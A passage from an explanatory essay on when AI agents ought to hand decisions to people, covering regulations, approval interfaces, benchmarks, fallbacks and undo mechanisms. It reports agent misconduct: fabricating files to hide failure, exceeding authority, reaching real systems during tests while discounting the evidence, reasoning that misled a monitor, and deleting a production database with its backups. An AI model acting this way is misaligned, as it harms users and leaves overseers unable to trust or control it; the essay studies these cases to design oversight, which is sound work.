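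One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how providers manage quality, and the rest were still in development.

The delay leaves time to add handoff rules to the standards, which is where the medical field put its alarm priorities. A provider that follows an officially published standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act, so providers would have a strong reason to follow a standard that set a waiting time. But there is reason to doubt that the drafters will set numbers. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the committee's members come largely from industry, and its guidance on accuracy describes metrics and methods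 without setting any thresholds.

### Singapore's checkpoints

In 2026, Singapore's government published a framework specifically for AI agents that addresses the step Article 14 omits. IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, advises organisations to define checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. According to *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a summary by the law firm CMS, human involvement should also increase with the task's complexity. An agent set up this way would have to ask the developer before deleting the shared records.

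The framework also treats the overseer as a possible point of failure. People may stop checking an agent that has worked well for months, a danger raised in the responsible ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Conventus Law's summary, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, says organisations should therefore train staff to resist automation bias and regularly audit whether oversight still works. It also mentions real-time monitoring and a way to escalate unexpected behaviour. Checking human oversight after deployment goes further than the car regulation, whose approval tests mainly examine the car.

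All this is guidance for organisations that deploy agents, and they choose where the checkpoints go. A company that regards deleting records as routine can leave out the checkpoint for it. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported that the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks for agents in October 2026.

### Proposals in the United States

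US federal measures of late 2026 focus on AI companies and their models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

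None of the three major proposals before Congress is law. According to the comparison by Hashim, Irwin and Ford, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft with the liability rule for unintended actions, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

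These tools suit dangers that come from the model itself, such as the ability to break into computer systems. A handoff depends more on the product built around the model. Two companies could use the same approved model, but one company's agent might wait for an answer before deleting the records while the other's might delete them after a minute without one.

| Instrument | Legal force | Closest thing to a handoff rule |
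|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | A person can override or stop the system |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Developers consider weak oversight as a source of risk |
| Singapore's framework | Guidance | Human approval at defined checkpoints |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and outside audits |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposals | The government can block a dangerous model |

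### What agent products already do

Many products have controls that no law yet requires, because users find them useful. Feng and colleagues looked for these controls in 22 systems, from commercial products such as Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT Agent to research prototypes. They read papers, watched demonstrations, tried the systems where they could, and grouped screenshots of the controls by function. This method is good for finding out what designers have thought of, but it can't show how common a control is across the market or whether anybody uses it.

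Approval prompts are the nearest equivalent to a transition demand, but users can often change when they appear. Cursor, a coding tool, had an "auto-run" setting that let the agent approve its own actions, although the user's own rules took priority. Depending on the settings, the same product could require approval for nearly every action or almost none. The driving regulation provides no setting for turning off the transition demand.

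The user can also start the handoff, either by pausing or stopping the agent or by taking over the task. In OpenAI's Operator, a user could move the pointer over the agent's browser window and take control of it. Cocoa, a prototype for scientific research, let users assign each step of a plan to themselves or to the agent. This settles some handoffs before work begins, so the user knows which decisions to expect.

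In watch mode, Operator required direct supervision on sensitive sites. The mode also protected privacy, because Operator stopped taking the regular screenshots it normally used to see what it was doing. Feng and colleagues say it is difficult to decide when to turn watch mode on. If the agent misses a sensitive page, the user gets no protection, and if it reacts to too many pages, the user has to keep coming back to watch, a tradeoff that designers of hospital alarms also face.

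Many systems also display the agent's reasoning, plan and actions, and some let the user edit the plan before the agent starts. The display should help a user who returns after an hour away, but only if it matches what the agent is actually doing and includes enough detail to reveal a problem, but not so much that the user overlooks it.

The other two patterns are memory that users can inspect and correct, and sandboxes, which separate the agent from the rest of the computer. Few developers show whether a sandbox is still intact, so a user who approves a risky command because it will run in isolation usually can't tell from the screen whether it will.

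### Should the law regulate the interface?

Feng and colleagues propose making such controls compulsory, even though many developers already provide them voluntarily. Without a legal duty, a developer could remove a control if it was inconvenient or if a test showed that people used the product more without it. Feng and colleagues point out that law already regulates interfaces elsewhere, for example by requiring an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. A rule about the interface also affects the underlying system, since a pause button is useless unless the agent can pause.

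One proposal is to start with the controls that developers have the least commercial reason to build, such as the sandbox indicator. By that test, a pause button can probably wait because customers want one. Approval prompts need more legal backing because each one slows the product down. Developers may have the least incentive to check whether the user is still there and plan for when the user doesn't respond, since customers will hardly notice these safeguards until something goes wrong.

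On enforcement, Feng and colleagues also recommend that regulators test how a required control affects real users before relying on it, and that government institutes and independent evaluators check that it works as intended. User tests matter because a prompt can meet a legal requirement and still become something people routinely dismiss, as cookie banners have. Feng and colleagues add that an agent might learn to phrase its requests in ways that nudge people towards approval, which testing the control alone wouldn't reveal.

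### Do users really oversee their agents?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a developer who approves an agent's actions has two jobs at once, getting working tests and judging whether each step is safe. Judging safety requires expert knowledge of the task, a memory of what the agent has done so far, and some idea of what could go wrong, but wanting working tests gives the developer a reason to hurry.

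People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers overseeing coding agents. The developers treated the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and often work. The second fails in the database case because deleting the records is what makes the tests pass.

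Agents can give users a false account of their work. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that couldn't complete a task hid the failure, for example by fabricating files. Approval based on such an account is a very weak safeguard, even if the user reads the account carefully.

The paper is a position paper, and its main text gives no figures for how often users approve, refuse or interrupt. Those rates would be hard to interpret on their own. A user who approves 95 of 100 prompts may have stopped reading them, or the agent may be asking about 95 harmless things. Rare interruptions could mean that the agent is doing well or that nobody is watching. The research on hospital alarms had the same difficulty interpreting nurses' slow responses.

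Mitchell and colleagues suggest several measurements that would help to separate these explanations:

- **Review time.** If a user spends 20 seconds approving a change to three files and 20 seconds approving a change to thirty, the second review was probably superficial.
- **Disagreement.** A user who refuses fewer and fewer requests as the session goes on, or as the work gets more complex, may be tiring.
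- **Requests for more information.** A careful reviewer should ask more questions when more is at stake.
- **Planted errors.** The organisation inserts a known mistake into the agent's output and sees whether the user catches it.

Planted errors give the most direct evidence, because the right answer is known in advance. But an organisation that plants a harmful command has to be certain that approving it does nothing. All four involve watching people at work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the data to judge performance, and that staff might learn to score well without overseeing any better, for example by leaving a prompt open for a minute before clicking.

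Poor approvals can also affect future agents. Developers often use human feedback in training and judge agents partly by how users respond to them. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make further careless approvals more likely. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this loop is possible but don't claim to have observed all of it.

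Mitchell and colleagues think better explanations would help less than some people expect, because users seldom read them closely and may trust an agent more just because it gave one. No interface can prevent fatigue during a long session, so they want employers to provide breaks and rotate staff. They also want employers to avoid having an output approved by someone who benefits from it, which a developer working alone can't do.

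Others expect oversight to become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned, meaning that they more reliably pursue what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. The database case also suggests that even a well-aligned agent would sometimes need to ask a person for facts it lacks. The agent there could have excellent intentions and still not know whether another team needs the records.

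The commercial obstacle may be harder to overcome. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence suggesting that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI. A developer who adds a pause for thought before each dangerous action could therefore lose customers to one who doesn't. That makes the pause a strong candidate for legislation under Feng and colleagues' test.

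## When should an agent have to ask, and how long should it wait?

A law that made agents pause before dangerous actions would have to address which actions count, how urgently the agent should call for a person, how long it should wait for an answer, and whether anyone is available to give one. The rules for cars and medical devices cover all four issues. Legislators could borrow from them, but would have to adapt each element to agents.

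### Which actions should trigger a request?

A car's operating limits describe where and when it may drive itself, for example on which types of road and in what weather. Location matters little for an agent, so its limits have to describe actions, such as which accounts it may use, how much it may spend and whose data it may change.

Some engineers already write limits this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an engineering handbook, gives a rule that an agent asks a person if its chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes that developers declare an "envelope" for routine work and specify actions that always need review. The software around the model enforces those reviews, so they happen even if the model doesn't request them.

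A legislator could turn this into a short list of triggers that neither the developer nor the user can switch off.

| Trigger | Example | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The cost exceeds a set amount | An invoice for £18,000 when the agent may spend £10,000 | Ordinary software that compares two numbers |
| Nobody can undo the action | Permanently deleting shared records | Ordinary software, if developers have labelled the agent's tools in advance |
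| The user didn't ask for the action | Posting on a forum in the user's name, after a request only to look for an answer there | Access controls in part, otherwise the model's judgement |
| Information is missing or contradictory | Two records give different years for the approved version of a document | The model's judgement |
| The surroundings don't match the instructions | Real systems turn up in a supposed simulation | A separate monitor, or the model's judgement |

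Such a list need not produce many prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million actions by the company's customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that had to ask before irreversible actions would do so about four times in a job of 500 actions. The estimate is rough because an AI model classified the actions one at a time and almost half came from software engineering.

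*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also favours defined intervention points, because people can't approve every action in a long chain. It would let developers relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. That makes sense for common actions, but a clean record on a thousand small payments is weak evidence that an agent will handle its first very large one correctly.

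### Agents that don't notice their limits

A list of triggers is no use if the agent passes a limit without noticing, and research from 2026 gives good reason to worry that this happens.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on short scenarios involving files, calendars, messages and purchases. Each model first chose whether to take a proposed action, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. It was then given 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with tools to carry them out and a way to question the user. Every model asked less often in the tasks than in its judgements. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgements but questioned the user in only 4.2% of the tasks. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a model's judgement about when to ask is evidently a poor predictor of when it will.

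Agents also miss gaps in their instructions. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed essential information from coding and database tasks and let models question a simulated human. The models solved 75–89% of the tasks when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to work out what to ask. Many gaps became visible only during the work. On the database tasks, one model found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. Asking questions at the start therefore can't replace asking them during the task.

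*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one safe to complete and one containing a reason to stop. The best model got both right in 59.5% of pairs. When the reason to stop appeared during the task, agents that failed to stop had usually already seen it in a tool's output. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

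Better models may not solve this by themselves. Liu and colleagues found that skill at completing tasks did not predict restraint. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested four models on 286 tasks based on real cases of agents exceeding their authority. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, and letting them reason for longer made almost no difference. In matched tasks, they overstepped 23.5% of the time under ordinary pressures and 17.6% of the time when malicious instructions were planted in their surroundings. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This supports asking, though it doesn't prove that asking prevented overstepping.

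The most worrying evidence comes from four real incidents, described in an assessment that Anthropic published in September 2026. Its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic found that the models pursued the task recklessly and tended to disregard or misread signs that their surroundings were real, which it called "biased reasoning". In the case that worried Anthropic most, strengthening those signs in reruns barely changed the model's behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model recognised that its target was real but assumed it had permission. A third stopped once it realised its surroundings were real, but usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode.

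Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated repeat of one scenario, its newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for the worst earlier model. Even so, the incidents show a weakness in any trigger that relies on the agent to interpret its own situation, because concluding that it should pause would keep the agent from finishing its task.

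The objection is much weaker against triggers that ordinary software can check. Software can detect that an £18,000 invoice exceeds a £10,000 limit without relying on the model's judgment. Written rules also help with triggers that software can't check. When Pochampally gave three models explicit rules about when to ask, the models applied the rules with 97–100% accuracy, and the few mistakes under plainly worded rules were all unnecessary questions. The cases were simple, so accuracy would probably be lower in a long, messy job.

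For triggers that need judgement, a separate monitor can provide a second check if it doesn't rely on the agent's account of itself. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. But a monitor that examined the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the most serious case, because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

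Training can also improve the agent's own judgement. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions, it got better at asking them and at completing tasks, including kinds of task it had not trained on. Anthropic's usage study found that its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though it may not stop at the right moments. A law can therefore require the triggers that software can check now and require tests of the others, much as the car authority induces faults to see whether the car asks for help.

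### Ranking requests by the cost of delay

The medical grid of severity and onset could also rank an agent's requests, with one change. When an agent has paused to ask, the dangerous action hasn't happened yet, so an unanswered request usually causes only delay. The damage an action could do should therefore determine whether the agent must ask, and the harm from waiting should determine how insistently it asks. Deleting the shared database records could be disastrous, so the agent must ask first, but a quiet message will do because the shop's tests can probably stay broken until the afternoon.

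An invoice with a deadline is more urgent. Suppose a purchasing agent may pay up to £10,000 without approval. At 3 pm it finds a supplier's invoice for £18,000 that is due today, and the bank's cut-off for same-day payments is 5 pm. If nobody answers and the agent holds the invoice, the supplier receives the money a day late and charges a fee. The company can put that right, and two hours is usually enough time for a person to step in, so this request would be medium priority on the medical grid. The finance manager can finish the current job but should deal with the invoice before starting another.

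Requests to approve payments of the same amount could deserve different priorities. A payment to renew an insurance policy that expires tonight would deserve high priority, because a day's delay could leave the company with an uninsured loss. Low priority would be enough if the payment were for an invoice not due for ten days.

Lawmakers would have to write new severity levels for money, data and legal rights, since the medical grid covers only injuries. They should also base the ranking on fixed rules wherever possible, because models respond unevenly to what is at stake. Pochampally compared pairs of scenarios designed to differ in one feature. Depending on the model, making an action irreversible reduced how often the model chose to go ahead by 17 to 63 percentage points, and raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. These figures are approximate because some pairs also differed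 in other ways.

Developers might mark too many requests as urgent, as device makers have reason to do with alarms. This would do harm, because each request takes some of the reviewer's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which studies approval requests from coding agents, found that safety was highest when the agent referred some, but not all, of its actions to a person. When it referred more, the reviewer's fatigue outweighed the benefit of the extra checks.

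But false urgency is easier to expose in an agent than in a hospital monitor. An auditor can look up whether a 5 pm payment cut-off existed, whereas once a nurse has stepped in, it may be impossible to tell whether the patient would have deteriorated. If a product repeatedly reported false deadlines, the regulator could require its developer to lower the ranking.

### Why a single waiting time fails

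The ten-second minimum works for cars because every handoff has similar time constraints, with the vehicle moving and a driver already in the seat. Agents' deadlines range from seconds to days. A trading agent may have a few seconds before a price moves, a booking site may hold tickets for ten minutes, and a public tender may stay open for a week. A ten-second wait would give a finance manager in a meeting too little time to respond, while a compulsory one-hour wait would lose the tickets.

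Waiting is also technically easier for most agents than for a moving car, because an agent can often just stop. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an "escalate" function that suspends the agent until the approver responds. Suspension suits the database records, which have no deadline, but if the purchasing agent waits past 5 pm, the delay has the same effect as deciding to pay late.

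The more useful part of the car rule is the sum behind it, in which the lead time before a planned event covers both the wait and the stop. A rule for agents could keep the sum and replace the fixed wait with the time a person needs:

lead time ≥ human time + time to reach a safe state

Human time is the time between the agent's request and a person's informed decision. It includes noticing the message and working out what the agent has been doing, and it should allow for slow responses.

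For the invoice, suppose that, according to the company's logs, the manager opens nine out of ten requests within 45 minutes. Checking an invoice of this size against the order takes another 15 minutes. If no approval arrives, the agent needs ten minutes to take the invoice out of the payment run and warn the supplier. The lead time is 45 + 15 + 10 = 70 minutes, so the agent must ask by 3:50 pm.

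The agent found the invoice at 3 pm and should ask immediately, as a car must when something unplanned happens. The latest time to ask matters if the agent finds the invoice later. If it asked at 4:20 pm and kept ten minutes to reach a safe state, the manager would have only 30 minutes for something that may take 60. The agent can still send the request, but it should prepare for no reply and must not press the manager to approve the invoice without reading it. A better agent would go through the day's invoices at 9 am, making the problem a planned event, like an exit on the car's map.

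Some deadlines are too short for a person to respond. If a trade must happen within five seconds, the agent may make it only if a person has authorised it in advance by setting limits.

If the wait is long, the situation may change before the answer arrives. After getting approval, the agent should check that nobody has paid or corrected the invoice in the meantime, just as an assisted-driving car should check again after the driver confirms a lane change.

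Badly worded requests waste time too. When Pochampally answered agents' questions with a plain approval, the agents went ahead in 97.5% of cases where they had simply asked permission, 75.0% where they had asked for both permission and information, and 33.3% where they had asked about timing. A muddled question may need a second round, which could delay the purchasing agent by another 45 minutes, so a rule could require agents to ask for one decision per request, in a form the user can answer fully.

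A lead time based on how long people take to respond is easier to manipulate than a fixed ten seconds. A company that wanted short lead times could point to staff who click "approve" almost instantly. The best answer is to measure the quality of decisions along with their speed. Auditors could exclude the times of reviewers who miss planted errors, so that careless clicking wouldn't shorten the lead time. Agents can log when they send each request and when the answer arrives, so auditors could have far more data than anyone has published about level 3 cars. A new product has no such records, so its developer would have to start with a cautious estimate.

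### One manager, twenty agents

Like an automated car, an agent could check that somebody is available before it starts. It would record who will answer its requests, confirm that this person can respond when requests are likely, and name a deputy. It wouldn't need a camera to monitor that person, because it rarely needs an answer within seconds. A reply to an opening message would usually be enough, though in a job that lasts for days the agent would check again before any irreversible step.

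Being reachable isn't enough when one person supervises many agents. Suppose the finance manager oversees twenty purchasing agents, and each finds an invoice above its limit at 3 pm. The manager opens the requests at 3:45 and must finish by 4:50 to leave the agents ten minutes to reach a safe state.

| | One agent | Twenty agents asking at once |
|---|---|---|
| Review time needed | 15 minutes | 300 minutes |
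| Review time available | 65 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Invoices the manager can review properly | 1 of 1 | 4 of 20 |
| Lead time | 70 minutes | 355 minutes |
| Latest time to ask | 3:50 pm | 11:05 am |

To get through all twenty, the manager could spend only 3 minutes and 15 seconds on each, less than a quarter of the time a proper check takes.

The average workload doesn't show this problem. One request per agent per day takes the manager five hours of an eight-hour day to review, which is heavy but possible. If the requests arrived at random times, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of only 12.5 minutes behind other requests. But a shared payment deadline makes them arrive together. Two requests per agent per day would take the manager ten hours, so the backlog would grow even if the requests were evenly spaced.

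Driverless taxis have already had a similar problem. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for advice, and they sometimes ask for confirmation at traffic lights that have lost power. When a blackout hit nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025, many cars did so at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the requests formed a backlog and that some late answers added to the congestion. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services that day, including one that delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Its remedy included giving the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

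A fixed ratio of staff to machines would not be a reliable safeguard. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. That could be ample or dangerously thin staffing, depending on how often the cars request help. None of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often theirs do, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

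An availability rule for agents should therefore limit the reviewing work each person receives. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, propose that organisations set a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk and track how long requests have been waiting. If the load exceeds the maximum, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The twenty-agent case suggests that organisations should also test this limit against requests that arrive at the same time, particularly where agents share a deadline.

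Many users will object that they start an agent so that they can do something else. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work alone. Anthropic's usage study found that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with long experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, which suggests that many were still watching, but users who have left can't interrupt the agent.

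The check can determine which parts of a job the agent may do while nobody is available, so it needn't keep anyone at a desk. The purchasing agents could start at 11 pm, match invoices to orders overnight and prepare the payments, leaving only payments above their limits for the manager. If all twenty requests were waiting at 9 am, the 355-minute lead time would end at 2:55 pm, about two hours before the cut-off.

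## What should an agent do if nobody answers?

When nobody approved its invoice, the purchasing agent could take the payment out of the day's run and warn the supplier, but few fallbacks are that simple. A car whose driver ignores a takeover request brings itself to a controlled stop, which suits nearly every situation. Software has no single fallback that works so widely. Stopping does no harm if an agent is drafting a report, but if it has sent two of the five invitations to a meeting, two people now expect a meeting that may never happen.

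The meeting example comes from *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), an early OpenAI paper on the subject. It proposes that an agent should always prepare its fallback before it starts, for example a small program that tells the two invitees if the agent has shut down. The program has to run without the agent, because the agent may be what failed. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Anthropic withdrew two models from all users in June 2026 after a US export-control order. An agent relying on either model could not have begun to plan its clean-up after the withdrawal.

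The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to halt "in a safe state", but Perez points out that such rules rarely define a safe state. For an agent, which state is safe depends on the job it is doing.

### Five possible fallbacks

| Fallback | When it suits | What it needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause and hold | No deadline, and nothing half-finished | A saved record of the proposed action and the work so far | The situation changes during the wait |
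| Finish the current step, then stop | Short steps that do damage if cut in half | Steps with clear end points | The current step may be the dangerous one |
| Undo completed steps | Half-finished work that is worse than none | Saved copies or reversing actions, and permission to use them | It can erase other people's later work |
| Continue with fewer permissions | Jobs with a harmless part still to do | Access controls that can shrink mid-task | The work may be wasted if the answer is no |
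| Ask another person | Urgent decisions that need judgement | A deputy with the authority and background to decide | The deputy may not answer either |

An agent can keep working while it waits for approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the proposed action, sends it to an approver, and lets the agent do other work in the meantime. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, sensibly requires anything that depends on the held action to wait too. For example, an agent waiting for permission to change a price can keep checking stock, but it must not email customers the new price.

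Common software for building agents doesn't always pause properly when it asks for approval. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used toolkits, five of which can ask for approval before an action. In all five, another action running in parallel could take effect while the agent was meant to be paused, so a user might reject a plan after part of it had already happened. The tests used small programs written to expose the flaw. In more realistic customer-service tasks, models tended to make changes one at a time, so the flaw had little chance to appear.

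Continuing with fewer permissions suits long absences, because an agent that can no longer delete or send anything can still read, compare and prepare. But *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* requires the reduction to reach every system that enforces the agent's access, so instructing the model to be careful would not be enough.

Asking a deputy only postpones the problem if the deputy is also asleep. The agent will eventually run out of people to ask, and it then needs one of the other four fallbacks.

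### Transactions and compensating actions

Databases have long handled a simpler version of the undo problem. To transfer £100, a bank subtracts it from one account and adds it to another. The database treats the two changes as a *transaction*, which means that either both take effect or neither does. If the power fails between them, the database restores the first account's balance. This works because a single system controls both accounts and nobody can act on the half-finished result.

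An agent's job often involves several organisations. Suppose an agent books a flight and then a hotel for a conference, but finds that the conference is full. The airline and the hotel don't share a database, and neither would freeze its records until the agent finished. The usual solution is the *saga*, which *POLAR* (2026) traces to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. A saga divides a long job into small transactions and pairs each with a *compensating action* that reverses its effect. If the job fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order, cancelling the hotel and then the flight. The order matters when one step depends on another. For example, an agent that opened an account and paid money into it has to withdraw the money before closing the account.

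Researchers have adapted sagas for agents. According to *POLAR*, a system called SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans the work, while another, STRATUS, keeps a list of completed actions for a separate "undo agent" to reverse. A language model generates SagaLLM's recovery steps, so somebody should test them before relying on them.

A compensating action may have a lasting effect, such as a £40 cancellation fee. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for a true undo: a complete record of the earlier state exists, whoever is acting already has the power to restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

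| Kind of action | What remains after the attempt to undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Nothing | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| Compensable | A limited cost that the user has accepted | Booking a hotel room that can be cancelled for a fee |
| Irreversible | The harm itself, or an important part of it | Emailing a customer list to a stranger |

The same action can belong in different rows. Deleting the shared database records is reversible if the agent can restore a complete backup, and irreversible if no copy exists. Reversibility also depends on what has changed since the copy was made. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved file also erased edits that somebody else had made after the save. Merging the two versions preserved edits to separate paragraphs, but somebody still had to resolve overlapping ones.

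Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five finer classes. They classed about 62% as only reading information and put 21% in the most serious class, which includes sending content to outsiders. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched them, and most of the others were stricter. A law that required agents to ask before irreversible actions would therefore need a rule for doubtful cases. Waghmare and Sufi put any action their system doesn't recognise in the most serious class, which is a good default.

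Undoing an action may also need other companies' cooperation. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared "rollback" systems for voiding agents' actions, much as banks void fraudulent payments. Chan and colleagues expect some resistance, for instance from online merchants, who would find it harder to predict demand if orders could be voided. They also warn that easy rollbacks could make developers and users less careful, and suggest charging for them through insurance premiums or deductibles. That worry applies mainly when somebody else pays for the rollback, since a company that has to repair its own database still has reason to avoid mistakes.

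### Halfway through moving a database

Suppose a web shop asks an agent to move 400,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. The shop closes its website from 10 pm to midnight for the job. The agent moves the records in 40 batches of 10,000, spending three minutes on each, and deletes each batch from the old database after copying it.

At 11 pm, after moving 20 batches, the agent finds that some of the remaining customers have two delivery addresses, while the new database has room for only one. It asks the user which to keep, but the user has gone to bed.

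Stopping at once is the worst choice. At midnight the website reopens, still using the old database, and 200,000 customers can't log in. Some open second accounts, which somebody must later merge with the originals. If the agent stopped mid-batch, somebody must also work out which records it had moved.

Finishing the job would take another hour and destroy the extra addresses. Moving the 20 batches back would also take an hour, but it is the best option. To reach that safe state by midnight, the agent would have to start immediately, without waiting for an answer.

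The agent could avoid this by copying the records, leaving the originals alone, and keeping the website on the old database until the end.

| Stage | What the agent does | What it does if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Has the shop make a backup that the agent can't delete, and tests it | Stops, since nothing has changed |
| Copy | Copies and checks one batch at a time | Finishes the current batch and holds |
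| Switch | Closes the website for five minutes, copies any recent changes, and connects the website to the new database | Doesn't begin; if it has begun, completes the switch if all checks pass, and otherwise reconnects the old database |
| Retire | Deletes the old database | Keeps the old database until somebody approves the deletion |

The end of each batch is now a *checkpoint*, where the agent can stop overnight without harm. When the question about addresses arises, the agent is at most three minutes from a checkpoint, and waiting there only uses some storage. Freezing would do damage only during the switch, so the agent should confirm that somebody is available before it begins that stage.

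Using checkpoints means the shop pays for two databases for a while, and the agent has to track changes customers make during the copying. Going back gets harder once customers place orders in the new database, because the old one has no record of them. The shop could record new orders in both for a few days.

A staged plan is not enough by itself. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, Alexey Grigorev describes how his coding agent wiped the live systems of his online course site while he was moving another website to Amazon's cloud in sensible stages. According to Fortune (2026), a setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the software to misidentify which systems were real. The agent also deleted backups, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026). Grigorev eventually got the database back, but backups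 are a poor checkpoint if the agent can delete them.

### Does silence mean yes or no?

Silence doesn't show what a user thinks of a particular action, because the user may never have seen the request. Treating silence as consent also lets an agent go ahead when nobody is there to notice the damage. It can still be useful, because many requests are harmless and a user who starts a job and walks away presumably wants it finished. An agent that waits all night over a trivial question loses most of its value. For actions that a system has held back for further checks, however, *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* requires the system to deny the action if the time runs out.

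Treating silence as refusal is safer in most cases, and lawmakers sometimes write this rule into bills. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the government order a company to shut down an AI system after a serious incident. The company could ask for reconsideration, but if officials made no decision within five days, the request would count as refused and the order would stand.

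Treating silence as a refusal can cause harm, because inaction has consequences too. An insurance policy may expire overnight, and a half-moved customer database gets worse when the website reopens. It also records a decision that nobody made. An agent should drop a plan that was refused, but if nobody answered, it should keep the question open or ask again later. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tested five programs that surround a model and carry out its actions, and four of them wait indefinitely for an answer. This avoids assuming what the user would say, but the job may never finish. One option the paper describes is to keep waiting and send a single reminder.

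With *timed default approval*, the agent announces that it will act at a set time unless somebody objects. For example, a user might agree in advance that the agent can renew an insurance policy an hour before it expires if the price has risen by less than 5%. This suits cases where delay is the main danger. However, the agent will act even if nobody has read its message, and a developer could make the notice period so short that objecting is impractical.

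Timed approval is defensible if the user agreed to the specific rule beforehand and the agent can easily undo the action. The earlier agreement authorises the action, and the waiting period gives the user a last chance to stop it. Timed approval is a bad way to authorise anything irreversible that the user hasn't considered.

For most other requests, an agent that gets no answer should not take the proposed action, but it should still be free to carry out the fallback. In the database case, the agent may not discard any addresses without an answer, but it still finishes the current batch and checks it. The insulin pump that returns to a pre-programmed background dose works the same way, because a person approved that fallback in advance.

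### Should restarting need a person?

An automated car that has stopped itself can't drive off again without manual input. Whether an agent needs the same restriction depends on why it stopped. If it lost its internet connection for a minute, it can reasonably resume by itself after checking that nothing has changed. If a person pressed stop, or the agent stopped because nobody answered, a person should have to restart it, because otherwise the agent could get around the stop by waiting.

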